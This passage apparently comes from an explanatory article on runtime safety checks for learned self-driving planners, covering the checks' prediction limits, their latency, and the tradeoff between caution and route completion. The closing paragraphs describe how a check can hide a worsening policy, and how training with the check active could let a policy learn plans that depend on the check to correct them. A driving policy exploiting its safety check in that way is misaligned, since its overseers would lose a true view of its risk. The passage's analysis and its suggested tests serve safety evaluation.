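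Predictions can also be wrong. CLRE tests each plan against only the most likely movement of every other road user. If a pedestrian has a 60% chance of waiting and a 40% chance of stepping out, it tests the plan only against the pedestrian waiting. When Hu and colleagues included every movement with a probability of at least 10%, the share of moments with no acceptable plan rose from 11.2% to 22.6%, so the car depended on its fallback more often. The system is also still too slow for real driving, since each decision takes about 230 ms and the simulation needs one every 50 ms.

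Extra caution has drawbacks that a score may not show. With another planner, DriveTransformer, CLRE cut collisions from 20 to 5 on 11 routes, but route completion fell from 85% to 71%. Sudden braking can also cause a rear-end collision, which AlpaSim doesn't count as the car's fault. Controllers also don't always brake as planned. When Gao and colleagues passed Lao Siji's plans straight to the simulator's controller, the car spun in 32 of 433 scenes because the controller steered when the plan required more deceleration than the brakes could give.

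A good check can also hide a policy that is getting worse. Suppose a policy proposes a plan leading to a collision in 10 of 1,000 scenes, and the check stops 95% of those plans. The expected number of collisions is 0.5. If fine-tuning doubles the number of dangerous plans, expected collisions rise to 1, and a test of 1,000 scenes can't detect the difference. Interventions would rise from about 10 to about 19, which is much easier to notice.

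Something similar happened in the AlpaSim comparison. Lao Siji's full system scored 0.13 higher than its closest rival, garage. When both policies' plans were passed straight to the controller, the scores were 0.785 and 0.774, too close to tell which policy was better. The full system's lead came from its speed layer, which readers couldn't have learned from the combined score alone.

If the check is also active during fine-tuning, the problem could grow, because the policy never receives the penalty for a crash that the check prevents. A progress reward could then favour plans that need the check to correct them. None of these studies tests for this, but a developer can look for it by running each new version in simulation with the check switched off, and by recording how often, how early and how hard the check intervenes when it is on.
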